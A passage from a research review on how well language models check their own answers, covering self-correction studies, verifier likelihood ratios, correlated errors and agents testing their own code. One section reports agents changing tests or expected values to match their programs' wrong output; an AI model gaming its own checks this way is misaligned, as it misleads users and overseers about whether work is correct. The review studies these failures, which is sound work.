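However, these plans came from the benchmark, not from GPT-5. A model that misreads a task when it plans may misread it the same way when it checks, and a test with supplied plans can't reveal this. The plans were also short. GPT-5's error rate here was about half a percent, low enough that a user checking Blocksworld plans could almost do without VAL, but that rate may not hold for plans with hundreds of steps.

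Reasoning models missed more errors in plans for agents that act in physical surroundings. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, a 2025 study, had several models pick out faulty actions. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right when it flagged an action, but it found only 62% to 68% of the faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 found 84% to 89%, with few false alarms.

### Where a second look helps

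In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to reconsider their answers once, without outside help. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, in which the solver must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Like graph colouring problems, they are hard to solve, but a model can easily check an answer by going through the formula one clause at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 76% to 94%, Mistral Large's from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%.

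The models hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one on these SAT problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected almost three-quarters of its wrong answers and made none of its right ones wrong. In graph colouring, by contrast, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own answers. Stechly and colleagues had argued that how easy an answer is to check should make little difference to a language model. It appears to make a large difference for these newer models, though SAT is only one kind of problem.

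Elsewhere the gains were smaller and less reliable. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, which raised its score only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected 16% of the answers that were initially wrong and changed 27% of the initially right ones to wrong. If those rates held in further rounds, its accuracy would level off at about 37%. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

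The strongest case for spending test-time compute on self-checking is SETS (Self-Enhanced Test-Time Scaling), an approach from Chen, Ren and colleagues at Google (2025). It combines three methods that researchers had usually studied separately, and it uses no outside verifier. The model writes several answers to a question, then checks each one and revises any it judges wrong, until it approves the answer or reaches a set number of rounds. A majority vote then picks among the final answers.

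Chen and colleagues compared SETS with voting alone, revision alone and two ways of selecting answers by self-evaluation, using the same number of output tokens for each method. They tested four models on trip and meeting planning, logic puzzles, mathematics and predicting program output. SETS did best in most cases, with accuracy gains of up to 10.9%. Voting alone soon stopped improving, while SETS kept improving with larger budgets. The comparison favours SETS a little, because the curves show each method's best configuration at every budget and SETS had two settings to tune where the other methods had one. Still, a clear advantage over voting is stronger evidence than an advantage over a single answer, because voting also uses the extra computation.

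The same study has evidence on where the method works. Chen and colleagues measured how well each model found errors in its own answers and then how much two rounds of correction changed its score. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model.

| Task | Share of its errors it caught | Share of its error reports that were right | Score before correction | Change after two rounds |
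|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 72% | 97% | 77.1% | +13.0 points |
| Meeting planning | 66% | 74% | 74.3% | +12.1 points |
| Logic puzzles | 62% | 76% | 68.0% | +14.7 points |
| AIME mathematics | 38% | 30% | 73.3% | 0 |
| MATH 500 mathematics | 56% | 15% | 94.8% | −1.8 points |

These figures imply that the model rejected fewer than 1% of its correct trip plans, but at least one in six of its correct answers to MATH 500. The model can check a trip plan against a list of requirements, such as how many days to spend in each city. When a mathematical answer is a single number, the model may have to solve the problem again to check it, with the same chance of going wrong. It also had few wrong answers to fix on MATH 500, so rejecting correct ones could do more harm.

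### Errors that models miss in their own work

Planning rules and logical formulas specify exactly what a judge should check. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do a much more open-ended kind of review. Each model read everyday descriptions of a world with unfamiliar physics. In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and in the third every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

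Each model worked out the rules, restated them precisely and used them to make predictions. It then reviewed its written work in a fresh session and reported whether any earlier step contained an error. Each model did this five times in each world. Two language models graded the work, and a human settled their disagreements.

When reviewing their own flawed attempts, the models wrongly reported no earlier error in 22 of 30 cases. They did so in 5 of 6 cases in the first world, 7 of 9 in the second and 10 of 15 in the third. By model, the totals were 12 of 14 for Gemini, 6 of 10 for Claude and 4 of 6 for GPT-5.5. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that recent models can overlook most of their own mistakes.

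Many of the mistakes came from applying ordinary physics. In the shrinking world, the models predicted the right direction of change in all 60 numerical cases but the wrong amount in 23, usually because they had used a standard formula. A model that defaults to the standard formula when solving a problem may also accept it when reviewing the answer. Some other "errors" broke the test's unusual rules, such as calling a body "denser" in a world where the concept of density was banned, and a reviewer could reasonably have let those pass. Zhang also reports the rate of missed errors only for flawed attempts, so the figures don't show how often a model wrongly flagged correct work.

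*Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) points the other way, although it tested a different kind of check. The researchers took tax problems and inserted contradictions into the descriptions of the taxpayers. One description stated that Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017 and also that they file separately. GPT-5 mini ignored the conflict and calculated a tax bill of $6,621, the correct answer before the contradiction was added. When asked in a separate call only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, it named the contradiction.

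This was typical of the four models that solved ordinary cases accurately. When asked to solve the contradictory cases, they declined to answer at most 15%, although the prompt allowed them to decline. When asked to check the facts, they flagged 75% to 83% of the same cases as contradictory and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the sound ones. This check took one extra call and caught more contradictory cases than running the solver three times and looking for disagreement, which caught only 11% to 35%.

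The models caught at least 94% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over the number of dependants, partly because a child doesn't always count as a dependant in law. Across all six models, the checker also flagged 80% of the sound cases as missing facts, so only its reports of contradictions were useful. Sadowski and Chudziak had the models check the question, so their results aren't evidence that a model can recognise a wrong tax bill it has calculated itself.

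### What each study counts as success

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things.

| Study | What counts as success | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues | Correct final answer after up to 15 rounds | One answer; the same loop with a sound verifier |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct final answer after one or two rounds | One answer; voting |
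| Bohnet and colleagues | Valid final plan after up to ten rounds | First plan; the same loop with VAL |
| Stav and colleagues | Correct answer after one revision | First answer |
| Chen and colleagues (SETS) | Correct answer after revision and voting | Other methods with similar output |
| Ramani and colleagues | Correct label for a supplied plan | The benchmark's labels |
| Zhang | Admitting an error in flawed work | The graders' verdicts |
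| Sadowski and Chudziak | Noticing a contradiction in the question | The same model while solving |

Whether a method appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to arithmetic problems. After two rounds, the copies had written nine answers and scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a simple vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with first answers, so voting might have produced some of the same gains.

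The wording of the first prompt matters for the same reason. Huang and colleagues re-examined a writing task on which self-correction had raised a model's score from 44% to 67%. The request for a revision had stated requirements that the original prompt left vague. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

Final accuracy is the right measure for deciding whether to run another round of checking, but someone who already has an answer approved by the model needs to know how likely that answer is to be correct. Repeated checking can raise accuracy a great deal while the model still approves most of the remaining wrong answers, as happened in Bohnet and colleagues' experiments.

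## Why a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence

### What an approval does to the odds

Three rates determine how far a user can trust an approved answer. Let *p* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is its false acceptance rate. Out of all the answers, the verifier accepts a fraction *pt* that are correct and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* that are wrong. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

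*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Before the check, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). After an approval, they are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*.

The factor *t*/*f*, the likelihood ratio of an approval, is how many times more likely the verifier is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

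If a solver is right 60% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct are 1.5 to 1. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones is twice as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Its approval therefore doubles the odds to 3 to 1, and one in four approved answers is still wrong. If the verifier accepts only 2% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds by 40, to 60 to 1, and about one in 61 approved answers is wrong.

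| Solver's accuracy | After an approval with ratio 2 | After an approval with ratio 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 91% |
| 60% | 75% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 99.9% |

An approval's strength as evidence is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This ratio depends mostly on the false acceptance rate. A verifier that accepts half of the wrong answers can't have a ratio above 2, even if it accepts every correct one, and a ratio of 40 requires a false acceptance rate of 2.5% or less. False rejections lower the ratio less, though they make the user pay for more attempts.

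Measured ratios for self-checking are often low. GPT-4's approvals of its own graph colourings had a ratio of about 0.65, so an approved colouring was slightly less likely to be right than an unchecked one. The SETS results imply a ratio of about 3.5 when Gemini 2.5 Flash approved its own trip plans, which raised the chance of a correct plan from 77% to 92%. On AIME problems the same model's ratio was about 1.1, so approval raised the chance of a correct answer only from 73% to 75%. GPT-5's ratio was at least 99 on the short PlanBench plans, but it had not written those plans itself.

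### Verifier gain across 37 models

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and academic subjects. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

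Their main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. In terms of the three rates, this is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A verifier's approval is no evidence that an answer is correct if the verifier accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. For a solver with 60% accuracy, approval raises the probability that an answer is correct by 15 percentage points if the verifier accepts correct answers at twice the rate of wrong ones, and by 38 points if it accepts them at 40 times the rate.

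Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to predict how much a solver improves when it keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested this with 144 pairs of solver and verifier, and the actual improvements followed the predicted ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three. The prediction can fail when question difficulty varies a lot. If a solver always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, a perfect verifier has a gain of 50 points, but resampling does not raise the solver's accuracy.

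Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from being checked by another model in the same family, and most from being checked by a model from a different family. More accurate solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training had the same effect on the Qwen3 models. It raised their solving accuracy by 35.4% but lowered their gain from self-checking, and it made them much more useful as checkers for other families.

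To test whether similarity was responsible, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical representations of their content and measured how similar they were for each pair of models. The more similar the solver and verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The gain from verification also shrank as similarity increased between models from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

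Some of the advantage of cross-family checking comes from having more errors to correct. A solver with 95% accuracy can gain at most five percentage points. When a strong model checks itself, most of the answers are already right, whereas in the cross-family average the same model judges many weaker solvers that make more errors. Accuracy also complicates comparisons based on similarity, since two accurate models may write similar solutions partly because both are right.

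This arithmetic can't explain the rising false acceptance rate, but something other than self-checking might. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks and found that stronger solvers' errors are harder to spot. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its ratio of true to false acceptance rates would have been at most 3.1 for the weaker solver and 1.2 for the stronger one. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to reason consistently from an early mistake. When a strong model misses its own errors, other models might therefore miss them too.

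Another explanation, which Lu and colleagues suggest, is that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so another check has little left to find. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families, which gained more from self-checking.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 first drafts are wrong, and the model can recognise 30 of those 40. If it doesn't check while solving, a separate check will catch the 30 and accept the other ten, a false acceptance rate of 25%. If it finds and fixes the 30 before answering, a separate check will accept all ten wrong answers that remain. The false acceptance rate rises to 100%, although the model is as good at checking as before. The user is better off, since 90% of the answers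 are now right, but the model's approval adds no information.

The phrase search can't establish this by itself, because a model may write "wait" without checking anything, and the newer families differ from the older ones in many other ways. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined how reasoning models use their checks and gives the hypothesis some support. On average, models checked individual steps 19.1 times per solution and the finished answer 6.1 times. When a check of a step led to a correction, the corrected step was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that most checks of a finished answer just restate it, whether or not it is right.

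### An experiment that changed only the checker

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, ran a more controlled comparison. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and judged each solution sound or flawed. A fixed rule then selected the approved answer. If the checker approved several, the rule selected the one with the most votes, and if it approved none, the original majority answer was kept.

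In one version, the solver checked its own solutions. In the other, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked the same solutions with the same prompt and rule.

Votes are also evidence, so an approval has to outweigh them. On a development set from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11). An approval of the one-vote answer therefore needs a likelihood ratio above 32.4 to make that answer the better choice. If the votes split two, one and one, the threshold for a one-vote answer is 9.7, and in a tie any ratio above 1 is enough.

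On GSM8K, the small models' approvals of their own solutions had a ratio of only 1.6. Such an approval raises the chance that a one-vote answer is right from 9.7% to about 15%, far below the majority answer's 77.8%. An approval with gpt-oss-120b's ratio of 47.5 would raise it to about 84%.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Self-check: ratio | Self-check: change | gpt-oss-120b: ratio | gpt-oss-120b: change |
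|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 1.6 | −3.3 points | 47.5 | +5.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 1.3 | −2.3 points | 11.8 | +5.9 points |
| JEEBench (engineering entrance exams) | 24.0% | – | −2.2 points | 48.9 | +3.5 points |

On GSM8K, self-checking fixed 18 wrong majority answers but replaced 57 correct ones with wrong ones. The stronger checker fixed 61 and replaced only two correct ones. Self-checking lowered accuracy even though its ratio was above 1, because the rule let a weak approval overturn a strong vote. If the rule had required a ratio of 32.4, that approval would not have changed the answer.

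Agrawal and colleagues examined 41 of the small models' self-checks on problems they had altered so that the obvious method no longer worked. In 83% of the checks, the model mentioned the altered condition but still approved a solution that misused it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each time she mows a lawn after the first four. The model copied this condition correctly, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

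The threshold of 32.4 is a rough guide. Agrawal and colleagues got 51.9 when they recalculated it on all the GSM8K problems, which is slightly above gpt-oss-120b's ratio. But overturning these three-to-one votes fixed ten answers and spoiled only two. Most of the answers that gpt-oss-120b overturned had much weaker support, so the approval had less to outweigh. The detailed form that the checker had to fill in was also unnecessary. The gains over majority voting rose to 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points when gpt-oss-120b compared the solutions in its own way.

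The checker, gpt-oss-120b, differed from the solvers in family, size and reasoning training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. It also doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b would have done better by answering the questions itself. Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to select by solving them, although it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the original ones. The clearest conclusion is that small models' approvals of their own work are too weak as evidence to overturn a vote. A current reasoning model could have a much higher ratio.

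Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting a model's votes by signals of its own confidence. The eight models had up to 32 billion parameters and included reasoning models. In 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, no weighting reliably beat a simple majority vote. Weighting changed the answer in 1.5% of cases, and the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

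### When checking is easier than solving

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it by an experiment in which a model answers a question many times and rates each answer, and the researcher discards the answers rated poorly. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. This resembles the verifier gain from self-checking, but the researcher filters the answers separately for each question, so a model can't raise its score just by rejecting every answer to the hard questions.

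The relative version of the gap divides the improvement by the room left for improvement. A rise from 60% to 75% closes 37.5% of the distance to a perfect score, and so does a rise from 96% to 97.5%. This makes the relative version better than the plain gap for comparing strong models with weak ones.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models without instruction or reasoning training, which gave 128 answers per question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models couldn't improve their results by judging their own answers. With suitable judging prompts, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds of training models on their own approved answers.

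This growth and the small self-checking gains that Lu and colleagues found in strong models can both be right, because the models in the earlier experiments rarely checked their work while solving. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in the older model families they tested. Their measure may matter too, since they reported plain gains, which have less room to grow in accurate models.

How well a model can check its own answers depends as much on the task as on the model. Song and colleagues tested four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, which a person can easily check by looking for repeated numbers. The largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers raised this by 17 points, but models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. On trivia questions, a model that doesn't know a fact has no separate procedure for checking it, and filtering gained less than one point even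 for the largest model, which answered 41% correctly.

Lu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their benchmarks, with larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Matrix multiplication showed little gain, presumably because the models checked a product by calculating it again. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often check answers this way, by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a correct answer.

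*The Future of Facts*, a more recent paper, qualifies the trivia result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight small models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it, and later training on other material damaged recognition less than recall. So a model can recognise a fact it has seen a few times without being able to recall it, but this gap closes once it has seen the fact often. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from different years.

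These tests mostly asked the models about values that the researchers supplied. Like GPT-5's test on supplied plans, they don't show how well a model judges its own answers. Recognition can also be unreliable after a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models with a new answer, the models gave it when asked but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

A model can be better at judging its own steps than at writing correct ones, and its approval can still be weak evidence. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a result from research mathematics that seems more favourable to self-checking. On difficult open-ended problems, three models judged their own steps correctly consistently more often than they wrote correct steps. However, a verifier that approves every step has a judging accuracy equal to the share of correct steps, so a model can exceed that share while still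 approving most wrong steps. Suppose half the steps are correct, and the model accepts 90% of those and 70% of the wrong ones. It judges 60% of the steps correctly, compared with the 50% it writes correctly, but the likelihood ratio of its approval is only 1.3.

Even a weak signal can be useful when a developer combines many judgments. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used self-checking to choose training examples for puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out who is who. They had Google's Gemma 3 4B model judge each of its solutions several times, discarded those with split verdicts, and trained it to prefer the solutions it had approved. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% after training with true labels. A 12-billion-parameter version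 that could also revise its answers reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% with true labels. Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts because it averages over many examples, but someone relying on a single approved plan doesn't have that protection.

### Three reasons for accepting a wrong answer

A model may approve its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when checking, because it is biased towards reasoning that resembles its own, or because it cannot tell correct from incorrect answers to that question, whoever wrote them. Checking with a different model can help with repeated mistakes, and rewriting the solution can help with the bias towards familiar reasoning. A model that cannot judge the answer needs better instructions, more training or replacement by a stronger checker.

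The explanations predict different results in three simple tests.

| Test | Shared errors | Bias towards familiar reasoning | Plain inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves the question again without seeing its answer | It often repeats the same wrong answer | No particular pattern | Its wrong answers vary |
| Another model rewrites the solution but keeps the mistake | The approval rate stays the same | The approval rate falls | The approval rate stays the same |
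| The model judges different wrong answers that are equally hard to spot | It accepts them less often | It accepts them less often if the reasoning is unfamiliar | It accepts them as often |

There is good evidence that a model repeats its errors. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, so the weights didn't change, and sampled eight answers to each problem. For each setting, he calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On MATH-500, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was 50.9% with reasoning and 37.9% without. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes, and in all nine comparisons restricted to problems where both settings had produced several errors.

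Reasoning also made the models' answers wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Users therefore see fewer errors, but having the model solve a problem again is less likely to expose those that remain.

The most direct evidence on judging comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. On average, a model accepted 71.0% of its own wrong answers, so its likelihood ratio could not have been much above 1.4. Some models accept more answers of every kind, and some write more convincing errors. After the researchers adjusted for both, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when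 the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted 60% of comparable errors by others would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

This means general inability can't be the whole explanation. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases, as the shared-error explanation predicts. But hiding the author's name does not hide a familiar style, so some bias towards familiar reasoning could remain. Jin and colleagues also found some unused ability in the models by asking a fresh copy of the model to describe only the visual detail that separated two possible answers. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones.

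Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found less favouritism than earlier work had suggested. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they repeated experiments in which a model chose between its own inferior answer and a better one from elsewhere, then replaced the model's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The judges often chose that one too. On average, uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for 89.6% of the judges' apparent preference for their own work, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

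That control is good at detecting inability, but it may miss errors that the models share. If the other model made the same mistake, the judge would accept both answers for the same reason, and the comparison would show no self-preference. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a preference for the model's own writing than against shared errors. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) similarly found little or no bias when four models decided whether to accept program-confirmed corrections to their own drafts.

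Where an error appears in the conversation can matter a great deal, even if who wrote it does not. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the model's own unfinished response or into the user's message. On average, 14 models without reasoning training corrected the error 64.5% less often when it appeared in their own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models were already able to correct it. The median example in ordinary training data contained no such words, but the median examples in two collections written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170.

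But Tsui had inserted those errors, and many were simple. When the errors were ones that models had made naturally and failed to correct, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them after they were moved into the user's message. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge or because they repeated the mistake, and the experiment doesn't show which. How well models can check their own answers also depends partly on training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practicing.

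These results make shared errors and inability more likely causes than favouritism, at least for questions with definite answers. Most of the results come from small models. A better test would collect wrong answers from a current reasoning model and run all three comparisons on the same questions. If the model still accepted a mistake after another model had rewritten the solution, but rejected different mistakes of similar difficulty, shared errors would be the best explanation.

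Using a different model as the checker reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and showed that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

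A second checker's approval adds less evidence when its errors overlap with the first's. Suppose two checkers each accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so each is 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. If their errors are independent, they will both accept 81% of correct answers but only 4% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 20. If they always accept the same answers, the ratio stays at 4.5, however many more such checkers the user adds.

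## Agents that test their own work

A model that can run commands can check its work by compiling a program, running it on an input or opening the file it has produced, instead of only rereading its answer. The results of these checks do not depend on the model's reasoning. But the model still chooses the tests, decides what result to expect and interprets the output, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

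*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a check that worked. The model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. Its first complete proof looked reasonable, but the compiler rejected line 13 because a substitution had changed both sides of an equation instead of one. GLM-5.2 replaced that step, recompiled the proof without errors and stopped with a correct proof.

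### How often agents catch their own errors

To find out how often this works, Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a version of the command-line benchmark that Sun and colleagues used to compare effort settings. Three language models read the record of each run, marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether its next checks exposed an error. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the result. This let them compare what the agent's checks had found with whether the solution was correct.

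| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Checks exposed an error, if the solution was wrong | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Checks exposed no error, if the solution was correct | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Solution was wrong, if the checks exposed an error | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Solution was correct, if the checks exposed no error | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
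| Agent repaired the solution, if the checks exposed a real error | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents almost always checked their work, although they weren't instructed to. Their checks passed about 90.3% of correct solutions and 38.6% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A pass was therefore weak evidence that a solution was correct, no stronger than a pass from some models that check by reasoning alone.

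The 51.5% figure also reflects how poor the first solutions were. Only 31.9% were correct, and a pass raised the chance to about half. Alarms were right 92.7% of the time partly because most first solutions were wrong. An alarm was still much stronger evidence than a pass, with a likelihood ratio of about 6. A failed test usually points to a definite fault, but a solution can pass and still have faults the agent didn't think to test for.

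Stronger models were not better at catching their own errors. GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct 49.2% of the time, but its checks exposed only 49.6% of the wrong ones, and its passes had a ratio of 1.8. The much weaker Qwen3.5-9B exposed 69.8% of its errors, with a ratio of 3.1. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that stronger solvers' errors in mathematics were harder to spot. The stronger models were far better at fixing the errors their checks exposed. GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of them, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

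Despite these weak checks, the agents' average accuracy rose from 31.9% on their first complete solutions to 57.3% on their final ones, a gain of 25.4 points, and every model gained at least 14.6. This is the study's strongest evidence that checking and revising help. The published rates imply that about 19 of the 25 points came from repairing errors that the first round of checks had exposed. Most of the rest presumably came from fixing problems that the agents found later.

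The study had no comparison group of agents that couldn't run checks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from working longer. An agent that can revise its work later may also write a quick first draft, which makes the improvement look larger.

The detection rate is approximate too. The judges counted an error as exposed whenever the output contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first, so some of the failed repairs may be errors that the agent overlooked in the output. On 20 hand-checked records, the three judges were correct about 77% to 87% of the time.

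### Why self-written tests miss errors

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked at what goes wrong in the tests themselves. Six models wrote programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The models worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) failed an independent comparison with reference results.

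Language models sorted the 249 failures into six categories, which can overlap.

| Weakness in the agent's checking | Failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Tests covered too few shapes, loads or outputs | 182 (73.1%) |
| Tests checked only general properties, such as symmetry | 175 (70.3%) |
| Tests shared an error with the program | 71 (28.5%) |
| Agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program's output | 30 (12.0%) |
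| Agent changed the program after testing and didn't test it again | 15 (6.0%) |
| Tests allowed errors too large to be useful | 11 (4.4%) |

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to calculate how a solid object moves under changing loads. It tested the program only on a cube with sides of length one, aligned with the coordinate axes, and every test passed. The independent evaluation included an object divided into distorted pieces, for which the program gave wrong results. A regular cube is a poor test for this kind of mistake because its pieces all have the same simple shape, so the code that handles distortion has little effect on the result.

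An agent can make the same error in its tests as in its program, just as a model can repeat a mistake when it checks its own answer. Kimi K3, for example, misunderstood a material parameter and used the same misunderstanding to calculate its tests' expected results. Running the code couldn't expose the error because the program's output matched those wrong results. In another task, Kimi K3 started with a correct expected value but replaced it with one that matched its program's wrong output.

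These percentages describe only failed submissions. Agents may have tested many of their correct programs just as poorly, so the study doesn't show how much each weakness raises the risk of failure.

Writing a correct program and writing a good test also seem to be different skills. Hamdi and colleagues separately asked 15 models to write tests that accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, succeeding on the first try 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests met this standard. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time and good tests 74.3% of the time.

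This suggests having one model write the code and another test it. In an exploratory experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code. Of their 85 submissions, 79 (92.9%) were correct, compared with 82.4% for GPT-6 Astra alone. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 88.2%, barely above Fable's solo score of 87.1%. But the solo scores come from single attempts in which the models couldn't run any code, so the improvement could come from running the code, from the second model or from both.

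In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran several models twice on each task of Terminal-Bench 2, which covers a broader set of tasks, and used a language model to assign each failed run a single main cause. For the four strongest models, poor checking, including stopping too early, was the main cause of between 47% and 60% of failures. Claude Opus 4.6 most often checked too superficially (36% of its failures), while GPT-5.3-Codex more often skipped the check or ran the wrong one (47%).

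The last figure seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that agents almost always check their work. This is partly because Luo and colleagues counted any check of the finished work, even listing a file to confirm that it existed. Hua and colleagues grouped irrelevant tests with missing ones. In one of their examples, a smaller model had to write a program that would clean up properly when a user interrupted it. The model ran three tests, but none simulated an interruption. The last one triggered a timeout, which follows a different path through the code, so the test passed and the bug remained. In another example, the model confirmed only 4 of the 11 properties the official evaluation required, and its last test commands contained formatting errors and never ran.

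Better checking would not have made all of these runs succeed. The agent in each run would still have had to fix a mistake, and Luo and colleagues' agents fixed only about half of the errors they exposed.

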